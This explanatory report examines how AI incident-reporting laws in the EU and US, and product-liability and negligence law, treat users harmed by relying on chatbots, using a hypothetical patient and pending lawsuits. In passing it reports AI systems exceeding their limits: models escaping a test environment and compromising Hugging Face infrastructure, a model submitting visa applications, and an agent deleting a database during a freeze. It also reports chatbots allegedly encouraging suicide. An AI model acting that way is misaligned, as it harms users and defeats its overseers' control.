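The table shows what five existing laws would require in two versions of a hypothetical case. In the first, Marta, a retired bookkeeper, asks a general-purpose chatbot whether she can stop taking a heart medicine. It wrongly tells her that she can, and she spends a week in hospital. In the second, she asks where to put her savings, follows the chatbot's advice and loses most of them.

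| Law | Who reports to whom | Hospital stay | Lost savings | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | Not for a general chatbot | Not for a general chatbot | No duty to publish |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | Possibly | Doubtful | No duty to publish |
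| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | No | No | Anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Frontier developers, to the state | No | No | No duty to publish individual reports |
| California's SB 243 | Companion-chatbot operators, to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention | No | No | Data from the annual reports |

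### The EU AI Act

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Providers must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, within 10 days if somebody died, and within 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

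Marta's week in hospital would count as serious harm to health under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which includes conditions that require hospitalisation. Her savings are a harder case because the draft's tests for property, such as whether the owner can still use it for its intended purpose, seem designed for physical objects. But the draft also considers the effect on a person's livelihood, which could help her.

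The main obstacle is that a general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system. That category covers listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in certain regulated products. Even if Marta had used a chatbot approved as a medical device, Article 73 would require a report only for a breach of fundamental rights, because separate medical-device rules cover injuries.

The EU has also postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for the listed uses, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it depends on the postponed rules to define a high-risk system, so it will probably apply to few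 systems until those rules take effect.

The draft guidance would also exclude incidents caused by "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors by the system-users", but not those caused by reasonably foreseeable misuse. People can easily be expected to act on medical advice, but the provider would be the first to judge whether a case was unexpected use or foreseeable misuse. The draft does cover indirect harm, including cases where a human decision comes between the system's output and the harm. In its four examples, though, the victims are patients, a loan applicant and job candidates, none of whom chose the system.

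Nobody close to Marta would have a duty to report the injury either. A business that uses a high-risk system must tell the provider about a serious incident, and the draft gives it 24 hours to do so. But a private user is not a deployer under the Act and has no such duty. The provider might learn of the injury only if Marta, her doctor or a journalist contacted it.

Article 55 is a better fit because it applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most powerful ones. They must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the EU's central AI regulator. But the Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, not for models. The Commission's draft refers providers to a code of practice and separate guidelines, which *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes as non-binding. If the definition for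 systems carries over, Marta's hospital stay could qualify, provided the company knew about it and thought its model was a likely cause.

Experts disagree even about whether much more prominent incidents must be reported. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta think the Act arguably did not require a report, while Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. In another case, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed no formal report, and the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. Given this uncertainty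 about break-ins, a company is unlikely to volunteer a report that one user spent a week in hospital.

Two recent changes could make such reports somewhat more likely or more useful. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office alone now supervises systems built on the same provider's general-purpose model, and will receive serious incident reports. These systems would include most leading chatbots. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has also published a reporting template and clarified that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But as Mengesha and colleagues point out, nobody has to combine the reports made under the two articles or publish them.

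### State laws in the US

California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, the few companies that train the largest models. Fischer and Presta write that these companies must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The 24-hour rule does not cover Marta, because under the statute it applies only to critical safety incidents, which Mengesha and colleagues summarise as catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss-of-control events.

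The statute defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It also limits the cause to a few kinds of model behaviour, such as expert help with weapons of mass destruction. If the same bad advice about heart medicine put a thousand people in hospital one at a time, the developer would probably not have to report any of the cases.

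New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. They shorten the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition, according to Fischer and Presta. That definition has already proved narrow. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials found that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's reporting threshold.

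Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, criticise the RAISE Act for relying on how much computing power a developer used for training. They would instead judge risk by a system's autonomy, its tools and where people use it, and collect reports from the whole supply chain. That could matter to users like Marta. If she had used a health app built on another company's model, the app's operator would probably have heard about her injury first, but the RAISE Act places its duties on the model's developer.

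California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs through a continuing relationship. As enacted in 2025, it requires operators to file annual reports from July 2027. Each report must state how many times the operator referred users to crisis services in the previous year and describe the operator's procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts. Neither version of Marta's case would appear in these reports.

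The reports will contain no count of injuries, even for users in crisis. The number of referrals could rise because more users are in distress, more people use the product, or the company has become better at detecting warning signs. Still, SB 243 is the only one of the five laws that requires a regular count of something that happens to ordinary users.

### Federal plans

The US federal process began with an incident in which no user was injured. In October 2026, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form. Aydogan (2026) reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then called disclosure mandatory for all AI companies. Its statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

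The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues. The members discussed no new laws or rules. They have 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle the government's approach. A discussion on 12 November was still about security, including how to encourage banks and energy companies to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

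*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices from the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise limits set by its operator. A chatbot that answers Marta's question badly has not broken any such limit. The Replit agent that deleted Jason Lemkin's database during a freeze arguably did, if Lemkin counts as its operator. The definition can therefore include some self-inflicted harm from agents, but almost none from chatbot advice.

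A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (H.R. 9333, 2026), would cover more. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) run a voluntary programme for reporting AI flaws. Representative Ross introduced it with two colleagues on 18 June, and the House referred it to its science committee. The bill also supports common definitions and a national database, according to House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*. A "flaw", as Quiver Quantitative's *H.R. 9333* describes it, includes accidents and adverse events even if nobody acted maliciously. Both versions of Marta's case could qualify, but reporting them would be voluntary.

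A separate House bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would make reporting compulsory. PYMNTS reports that companies would have seven days to notify the Commerce Department of certain dangerous incidents, such as a model trying to evade human oversight, a description that would not cover Marta's case.

### Reports from the public

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting systems in nine safety-critical US industries. They describe such systems by seven choices:

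- the goal, which is either to learn from failures or to hold somebody accountable;
- who reports, and to whom;
- whether the incidents concern safety, security or rights;
- how close an event must come to causing harm;
- whether reporting is voluntary or compulsory;
- whether reporters are named, confidential or anonymous;
- what happens after a report.

For self-inflicted harm, the second choice matters most, because existing laws rely on companies to report harm, but the user or a doctor usually learns of the injury first.

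CSET proposes a hybrid system in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. Companies would have to report certain incidents, individuals and groups could report others voluntarily, and the public, journalists and watchdogs could submit reports through an accessible channel. An independent agency would investigate significant incidents. CSET argues that each kind of reporting is inadequate alone. In healthcare, for example, voluntary reporting has missed incidents and produced data that researchers cannot compare.

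A public channel would mainly improve the disclosure stage. Marta or her doctor could report her injury without having to interest a journalist. Pesticides are a useful precedent because they can harm both the people who use them and consumers further down the supply chain. Wei and Heim describe a pesticide reporting network that includes farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and hospitals. A similar network for AI might have recorded the bromide poisoning even if the man's doctors had never published it.

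A public reporting channel attracts many reports that are irrelevant, wrong or impossible to check. Complaints about AI companies in the US consumer regulator's database already include billing disputes as well as injuries. Checking a report would often require reading the user's conversation with the AI, which may contain medical or family details. A public channel also doesn't help users who never notice the harm.

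#### Finding patterns in many reports

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, offer a way to learn from individual reports that may be unreliable on their own. Their method looks for groups that are overrepresented among the people who report. Let *m* be a group's share of all users and *k* its share of reports. Let *b* be the most by which its number of reports per actual harm could exceed the average. Then:

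group's risk ÷ average risk ≥ (*k* ÷ *m*) ÷ *b*

Suppose people over 70 make up 4% of a chatbot's users but 7% of those who report harm. They are overrepresented by a factor of 1.75. If they send at most 1.25 times as many reports per harm as the average user, their risk is at least 1.4 times the average. The test runs continuously as reports arrive and corrects for checking many groups at once. On real data about vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions, it found groups already known to suffer more harm, using a fraction of the data researchers had originally needed.

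This method partly solves the problem of attribution. Marta may not know whether the chatbot or her illness put her in hospital, but a cluster of similar reports from older heart patients would suggest a common cause. The comparison can still work when most harms go unreported, as long as differences in how readily groups report them stay within the assumed limit.

The method is much weaker at estimating how many people were harmed. Suppose a group sends 1.5 times as many reports per person as the average, and its unharmed members report at the average rate. If harmed members report at twice the average rate, half of the group must have been harmed. If they report at 11 times the average rate, only 5% were. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that reports alone are not enough to determine these rates. The method also reduces privacy, because the provider must disclose who its users are and people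 who report must give personal details such as their age or health.

### Confidential reports, as in aviation

Pilots can report their own mistakes to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, not the aviation regulator, runs the system and removes identifying details from the reports. With certain exceptions, the regulator cannot use these reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, according to Wei and Heim, and has revealed hazards that no other source had.

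This would help most with users who fear a penalty, such as an employee who secretly relied on a chatbot or a lawyer who caught an invented citation just before filing. It would improve disclosure, and sometimes recording, by giving people a reason to describe a mistake they would otherwise hide. It would do less for Marta, who has no employer or regulator to fear.

The design may not transfer easily. When the US rail regulator created a similar programme, also run by NASA, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would cooperate more, given how strongly they compete. They also note that anonymity makes it harder to investigate a report or hold a company accountable.

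Company staff could use a confidential system too, but Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, warns that a frank report could be as useful to a plaintiff as to a safety researcher. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours, which legally protect companies that report early and openly. If that protection also kept the facts from injured users, getting the extra reports would leave those users worse off.

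### Sampling hospitals

The US tracks injuries from ordinary consumer products without relying on injured people to file reports. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's National Electronic Injury Surveillance System collects emergency-department records from a sample of about 100 hospitals. Coders identify the injuries that involved a product, such as a ladder, and statisticians use the sample to estimate the national total. A fall from one's own ladder counts even if nobody else was involved.

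The same method could work for AI if hospital staff asked suitable patients whether they had acted on a chatbot's advice. Suppose each sampled hospital represents 50 hospitals, and the sampled hospitals together record 40 such injuries in a year (both numbers are invented). The national estimate would be 2,000, with a range of roughly 1,400 to 2,700 from chance alone. Incident databases can't be used to make this kind of estimate because nobody knows how likely an injury is to be recorded in them.

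Sampling would fix recording, disclosure and capture for injuries that reach a hospital, but attribution would remain difficult. Many patients will have asked a chatbot about their health without being harmed by it, so staff would need to ask what each patient did differently because of the answer. That takes time in a busy emergency department, and patients may not want their conversations in a medical record. Sampling would find Marta's hospital stay but not her lost savings, and it would miss most slow psychological harm.

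### Regular figures from providers

Providers could also regularly publish the number of harmful replies per million health conversations, along with the total number of such conversations as a measure of exposure. This would fix the gaps in detection and recording, because providers can search conversations that users never report. OpenAI and Anthropic have released some data of this kind, but voluntarily and without a common method.

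Mengesha and colleagues note that Article 72 of the EU AI Act and the code of practice for general-purpose models already require providers to collect and analyse data after release. Neither specifies how, so regulators could add a standard set of rates without creating a new kind of duty.

Providers could also count complaints. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which 81% of consumers who reported a product problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. A chatbot company is often both manufacturer and service provider, so it is the natural place to complain. China already requires AI service providers to offer a channel for user reports. Elsewhere, some developers have no such channel, and existing forms do not always record what harm occurred.

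The main drawbacks are privacy and legal exposure. Users may object to routine searches of their conversations even if the company shares only totals, and a published rate of harmful replies could become evidence in a lawsuit. Outsiders would also need a way to check the figures, such as an auditor who rates a random sample. The rules would have to cover all large providers at once so that companies were not put at a disadvantage for being open. Even accurate rates would mostly describe replies rather than the injuries that follow from them.

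### Leaving minor mistakes out

There are good reasons to keep most small user errors out of incident databases. The Commission's draft guidance justifies its focus on serious incidents as a way to filter out reports that require no action from authorities. Wei and Heim make a similar point about reporting thresholds that are too low.

Uswitch estimates that 5.4 million Britons have been affected. If each sent one report and an editor spent ten minutes on it, the reports would take 900,000 hours to process, or about a year's work for 500 full-time editors. Most would describe something like an embarrassing message or a bad purchase. Writing an entry for each would add little to what a survey or a provider's rate could show with less work, and it would put private mistakes on record.

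Small failures can warn of large ones, which is the argument against a filter. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. Safety researchers still value such reports because they reveal weaknesses before somebody is badly hurt. Similarly, an AI model that often gives slightly wrong doses may eventually give a dangerous one. But researchers can study those errors through samples and totals, so an incident database need not contain them all.

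Filtering reports by severity is easier to defend than filtering them by user error. Marta made a mistake when she trusted the chatbot, but the harm was serious enough to put her in hospital for a week. A rule that exempts harm caused by a user's unexpected error gives companies a reason to describe serious cases that way. Wei and Heim cite research on a similar problem in US data-breach laws. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also stolen the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

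## What the law requires of developers toward users who rely on AI

Reporting rules affect which harms the authorities hear about, but a user who wants compensation usually has to sue. In general, a company must take reasonable care not to injure the people who use its products, and a user's own mistake often reduces the compensation without ending the claim. Courts have not decided how far these rules apply to a chatbot's answers. The best-known US case ended in a settlement, and dozens of others are pending in San Francisco.

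Most of these lawsuits combine negligence and strict product liability claims. For negligence, the user has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm), failed to meet it, and so caused the harm. For strict product liability, the user has to show that a defect in the product caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Marta, the hypothetical bookkeeper who stopped taking her heart medicine on a chatbot's advice, could bring both claims.

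### Did the developer owe a duty of care?

A manufacturer clearly owes a duty to people who might be physically injured by using its product. It is less clear whether that duty extends to suicide, because courts have been reluctant to make one party responsible for preventing another person's suicide.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. The defendants argued that they had no special relationship with him. Florida law generally imposes a duty to prevent suicide only on those who have taken custody or control of the person, as a hospital does. Garcia accepted that the defendants had no physical custody of her son. But Florida also recognises a duty when someone creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control it. In May 2025 federal judge Anne Conway ruled that Garcia had alleged enough to meet that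 test.

The court ruled before seeing any evidence, at a stage when a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Eric Goldman, a law professor, points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the court could not yet consider what Google had done about concerns its employees raised in 2021.

Most of the cases against OpenAI are in California, where courts don't have to follow the Florida ruling. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. A chatbot company could argue that it has even less control over a user than a pastor has over a church member. But the families allege that ChatGPT made the users' condition worse, not just that OpenAI failed to help, and a duty not to add to a danger is much easier to establish than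 a duty to rescue.

OpenAI has also denied having a duty to warn in a case about harm to third parties, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman in a 2025 university shooting was planning. That argument is weaker if users have told the chatbot about their own suicidal thoughts, because the company's system then has direct evidence of who is at risk.

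#### Financial losses

Marta would find it harder to recover the savings she lost in the second version of her case than to get compensation for her week in hospital. Negligence law usually covers injury and property damage more readily than purely financial loss. One exception is negligent misrepresentation, in which somebody carelessly gives false information to a person who reasonably relies on it.

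In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a user in British Columbia won damages after relying on a chatbot's false statement. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Air Canada's actual policy did not allow applications after travel. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

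This helps Marta only a little. Air Canada was a deployer describing its own fares, which customers could expect it to know. The developer of a general chatbot has no special knowledge of where Marta should put her savings. The tribunal's decisions also do not bind other courts.

### Was the product defective?

Strict liability applies to products but not to services, so the two sides disagree about whether a chatbot is a product or a service. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), from a University of Minnesota law journal, notes that courts have typically treated software as a service. OpenAI also describes ChatGPT as a service.

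Garcia objected both to some of what the app's characters wrote and to how the app was designed. For example, the app did not confirm users' ages, its characters imitated human mannerisms, and users could not exclude indecent content. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it.

Marta's case could fall on either side of that line. A false statement about a heart medicine looks like content, but her lawyer could argue that the chatbot was defectively designed because it answered a dangerous question without asking about her condition. However, a lawyer can trace almost any bad answer to a choice the developer made in training the model, so this argument could turn every complaint about content into one about design.

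California has two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI* rely on this test, among other arguments. The second weighs the design's risks against its benefits. If the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

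One factor in the second test is whether a safer design was feasible. Google Research's trial of medical chatbots would be useful evidence that it was, because the agent that asked about the patient's background did better than the plain chatbot. The developer could reply that extra questions and refusals would also keep many people from getting good answers.

If a court decides that a chatbot is a service, Marta can still claim negligence. According to *Built to Blame*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, the court would then ask whether the service met a reasonable standard of care, which often comes from a profession such as medicine or law. Nobody has settled whether a chatbot that gives medical advice should meet a doctor's standard.

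A pending lawsuit raises that issue in a case similar to Marta's. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the plaintiffs are the parents of a woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication. They argue that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence.

#### Warnings and disclaimers

A product can also be defective if the company failed to warn users of a danger it knew or should have known about. Chatbots commonly carry a notice that they can make mistakes, and developers can argue that this notice is enough warning.

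*Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) gives that argument some support. ChatGPT gave a journalist a false summary of a lawsuit, and the man wrongly accused in the summary sued OpenAI for defamation. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company's warnings would have kept a reasonable reader in the journalist's position from taking the summary as fact. ChatGPT had also told the journalist that it could not open the document, and he did not believe the summary.

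But the court was deciding how a reader would understand a statement, not whether a product is safe. Marta cannot tell from a notice attached to every answer which answers could put her in hospital. In *Moffatt*, the chatbot's reply linked to the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

The plaintiff also has to show that a better warning would have made a difference. Under Florida law, people who never read a product's warnings usually cannot win a claim that those warnings were inadequate. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers, and Conway found this enough for the claim to continue.

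### Did it cause the harm?

Marta has to prove that she would probably not have gone to hospital without the chatbot's answer. In a civil case, "probably" means more likely than not.

Statistics alone may not be enough. Suppose that 2 in 1,000 similar patients go to hospital if they don't use the chatbot, and 3 in 1,000 if they do. These rates are invented. If the chatbot prevented no hospital stays, it caused one in three of those among its users, so any particular stay probably had another cause. In general, let *R* be the risk with the chatbot divided by the risk without it. Then:

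share of cases caused by the chatbot = (*R* − 1) ÷ *R*

This is more than half only if *R* is greater than 2. Evidence about Marta herself would be much stronger, such as a transcript of the chatbot's answer and a pharmacy record showing that she stopped collecting her medicine the same week.

Causation is a central issue in *Raine*, the lawsuit that the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine brought in August 2025 after he died by suicide. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI says his full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause his death. The company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it.

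If these facts are right, they make causation harder to prove but do not rule it out. The law does not require a product to be the only cause of a harm, and a company can be liable for making an existing illness worse. A jury would have to consider the effect of both the replies his parents object to and those that urged him to get help.

#### Suicide as an intervening cause

Even if a chatbot contributed to a death, a court may find that a later event, called an intervening cause, broke the legal connection. Courts traditionally treated suicide as an intervening cause because they saw it as the person's deliberate act. They made exceptions, for instance when the defendant had custody of the person or had caused a mental state in which the person could not control the impulse.

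Many courts now focus on whether a suicide was a foreseeable result of what the defendant did. That helps the families if they can first establish that the company had a duty to take care with suicidal users. Suicide is the outcome that duty is meant to prevent, so the company can hardly call it unforeseeable.

### How the user's own conduct affects the claim

Companies generally have to allow for foreseeable misuse, the ways people will predictably use a product even though they are not supposed to. A chair maker should expect people to stand on its chairs. A developer should similarly expect people to ask a chatbot about their medicines, even if its terms tell them not to rely on the answers.

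In *Raine*, OpenAI blamed Adam Raine's death at least partly on his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide*. The company pointed out that its terms prohibited asking for advice about self-harm and told users not to treat output "as a sole source of truth or factual information". The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had engaged with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

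The terms are probably a weak defence against the claims about physical harm. US courts generally don't let sellers use a contract to escape strict liability for injuring people, and minors can usually cancel their contracts. OpenAI would also struggle to call conversations about suicide unforeseeable, because it has estimated how common they are. But it published that estimate in October 2025, six months after Adam died, so his parents need earlier evidence of what the company knew.

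Contract terms matter more when a business loses money or data. If Jason Lemkin had sued Replit over his deleted database, the court would probably have started with what their agreement said about losses.

A related defence is assumption of risk, which applies when someone knows of a particular danger and freely accepts it. A programmer who switches off an agent's safety checks after reading that it might delete files comes close to this. Marta does not, because she knew at most that chatbots sometimes make mistakes, and she believed this answer. California courts usually treat this kind of risk-taking as part of comparative fault.

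#### An example of comparative fault

Comparative fault reduces compensation by the share of fault assigned to the injured person. If *D* is the total damage and *f* is the user's share of the fault, then:

compensation = *D* × (1 − *f*)

Suppose Marta's hospital stay cost her $100,000 in bills, lost income and suffering, and the jury finds the developer negligent but Marta 30% at fault for not asking her doctor. She would receive $70,000 in California. The result could be very different if the jury blamed her more or she lived elsewhere.

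| Marta's share of fault | California | Florida | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $70,000 | $70,000 | Nothing |
| 60% | $40,000 | Nothing | Nothing |

Florida now bars most negligence claims by people who are more than 50% at fault. Maryland is one of a few places that still bar a negligence claim if the injured person was at fault at all.

These rules make it harder to recover damages for self-inflicted harm than for harm to third parties. In the Key Largo crash, the jury assigned Tesla 33% of the fault and the driver 67%, and Tesla still had to compensate the bystanders for its share. If the driver had sued over an injury of their own under Florida's current rule, the same division of fault would have left them with nothing.

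Juries have no formula for choosing what percentage of the fault to assign to the user. If the user is a child, they usually ask how careful a reasonable child of the same age would have been. If the user has died, that percentage can also reduce what the family receives.

### Speech, choice and general-purpose tools

Developers have serious arguments against liability, especially for wrong answers. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones to eat. A US appeals court ruled that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. The readers' injuries were self-inflicted in the sense used here, and a chatbot's answer about mushrooms could cause the same harm.

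The judges worried that liability would make publishers afraid to share information. Similarly, if developers had to pay for every harmful mistake in a medical or legal answer, they might stop their chatbots from answering such questions at all, and people who can't afford a doctor or a lawyer would lose the most.

Developers also argue that the US First Amendment's protection of free speech gives users a right to receive what a chatbot writes. Conway let the companies in Garcia's case assert their users' rights, but was not prepared "at this stage" to hold that the output was speech. She thought the companies had relied on comparisons with video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a language model are speech. Another judge could well disagree, since people use chatbots to get ideas and information, much as they use books.

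The speech argument is most convincing for general information and weakest for personal instructions. A doctor can be liable for telling a patient to stop taking a medicine, even though the advice is only words. The court in *Winter* also distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It suggested that software that fails to work as designed might also be a product. A chatbot that writes Marta a schedule for stopping her medicine resembles both a book and a chart.

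The argument from user choice is that adults should be free to use an imperfect tool if they find it helpful. A design that harms some users may help many others, and removing it can also do harm, as the complaints after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o suggest. Courts therefore have good reason to consider benefits as well as injuries. But the argument is less persuasive when users can't judge the risk, and in several experiments people overestimated how much AI had helped them.

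Developers of general-purpose tools can also say that they cannot foresee every use. A company that makes paper isn't responsible for what people write on it, and the maker of a health app built on a general model may be better placed than the model's developer to add medical safeguards. But a chatbot receives Marta's question before it answers, so its developer has a chance to respond to that particular use. However, monitoring conversations more closely for danger reduces users' privacy.

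### Where the cases stand in December 2026

Garcia's case will not resolve any of these issues. ABC 17 News reported that, according to a court filing on 7 January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google had agreed to settle it, and that they also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not immediately available. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or, with good cause, reopen the case. That period ended in April. Other plaintiffs can still cite the 2025 ruling, but no jury decided whether the app was defective or caused the death.

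*Raine* is one of twelve lawsuits against OpenAI that a California court coordinated in February 2026. The plaintiffs allege, among other things, that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a motion that discusses eight of the cases. Five of those eight involve deaths, of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, so the litigation concerns adults as well as children.

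By 1 December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, and a central issue was still whether ChatGPT is a product or a service (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father told KQED that ChatGPT had made his son believe that someone with his character was going to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, 2026).

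Some plaintiffs are users who survived. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a Florida pastor's claim that ChatGPT's medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. The pastor's case could show how courts treat bad advice without the added difficulty of suicide.

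*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. The eight mainly accuse the company of claiming without basis that its products are safe. Their examples include dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions and poor tax advice, so the suits cover some of the ordinary harms that rarely lead to a private lawsuit. When a company misleads the public, consumer protection laws often let a state seek penalties without proving how each user was injured, which avoids much of the difficulty over causation.

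#### The verdict against Meta and Google

The social media trial in California has influenced this area more than any chatbot case. The plaintiff, a user known as K.G.M., alleged that the companies deliberately designed their platforms to be addictive. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial began, according to Associated Press' *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial* (2026). In March 2026 the jury found the remaining companies, Meta and Google, liable.

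The verdict shows that a jury can hold a technology company responsible for harm to its own users, even though those users chose the product and kept using it. Like Garcia, the plaintiffs in the social media cases focus on design, partly because US federal law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. A chatbot company may find it harder to use that protection because its own system writes the text.

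But one jury's verdict does not bind the judge in the ChatGPT cases. Evidence that an app's features kept a child scrolling for years also differs from evidence that one wrong answer put someone in hospital, so the verdict helps people who allege dependence on a chatbot more than it helps Marta.

### The EU's new product liability directive

The European Union's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet, and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. It is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under a 1985 directive that does not mention software, although a substantial update can make an existing product count as new.

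The new directive compensates only certain types of damage, so it would help some relying users and not others.

| Harm to the user | Covered type of damage? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Marta's week in hospital | Yes | Personal injury |
| A psychological illness that a doctor recognises | Yes | Medically recognised damage to psychological health |
| An agent deletes somebody's family photos | Yes | Destruction of data not used for professional purposes |
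| An agent deletes a company's database | No | The data are for professional use |
| Marta's lost savings | No | Purely financial loss |
| Embarrassment over a message a chatbot drafted | No | No injury or medically recognised illness |

Even when the law covers an injury, the user still has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage. The directive makes this easier in some cases. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causal link that the user has shown to be likely.

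The directive also limits several of the defences developers use in the US. A company cannot exclude its liability through its terms of use. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, which can include misuse by children. Warnings alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. But a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault, as Marta might be for not asking her doctor.

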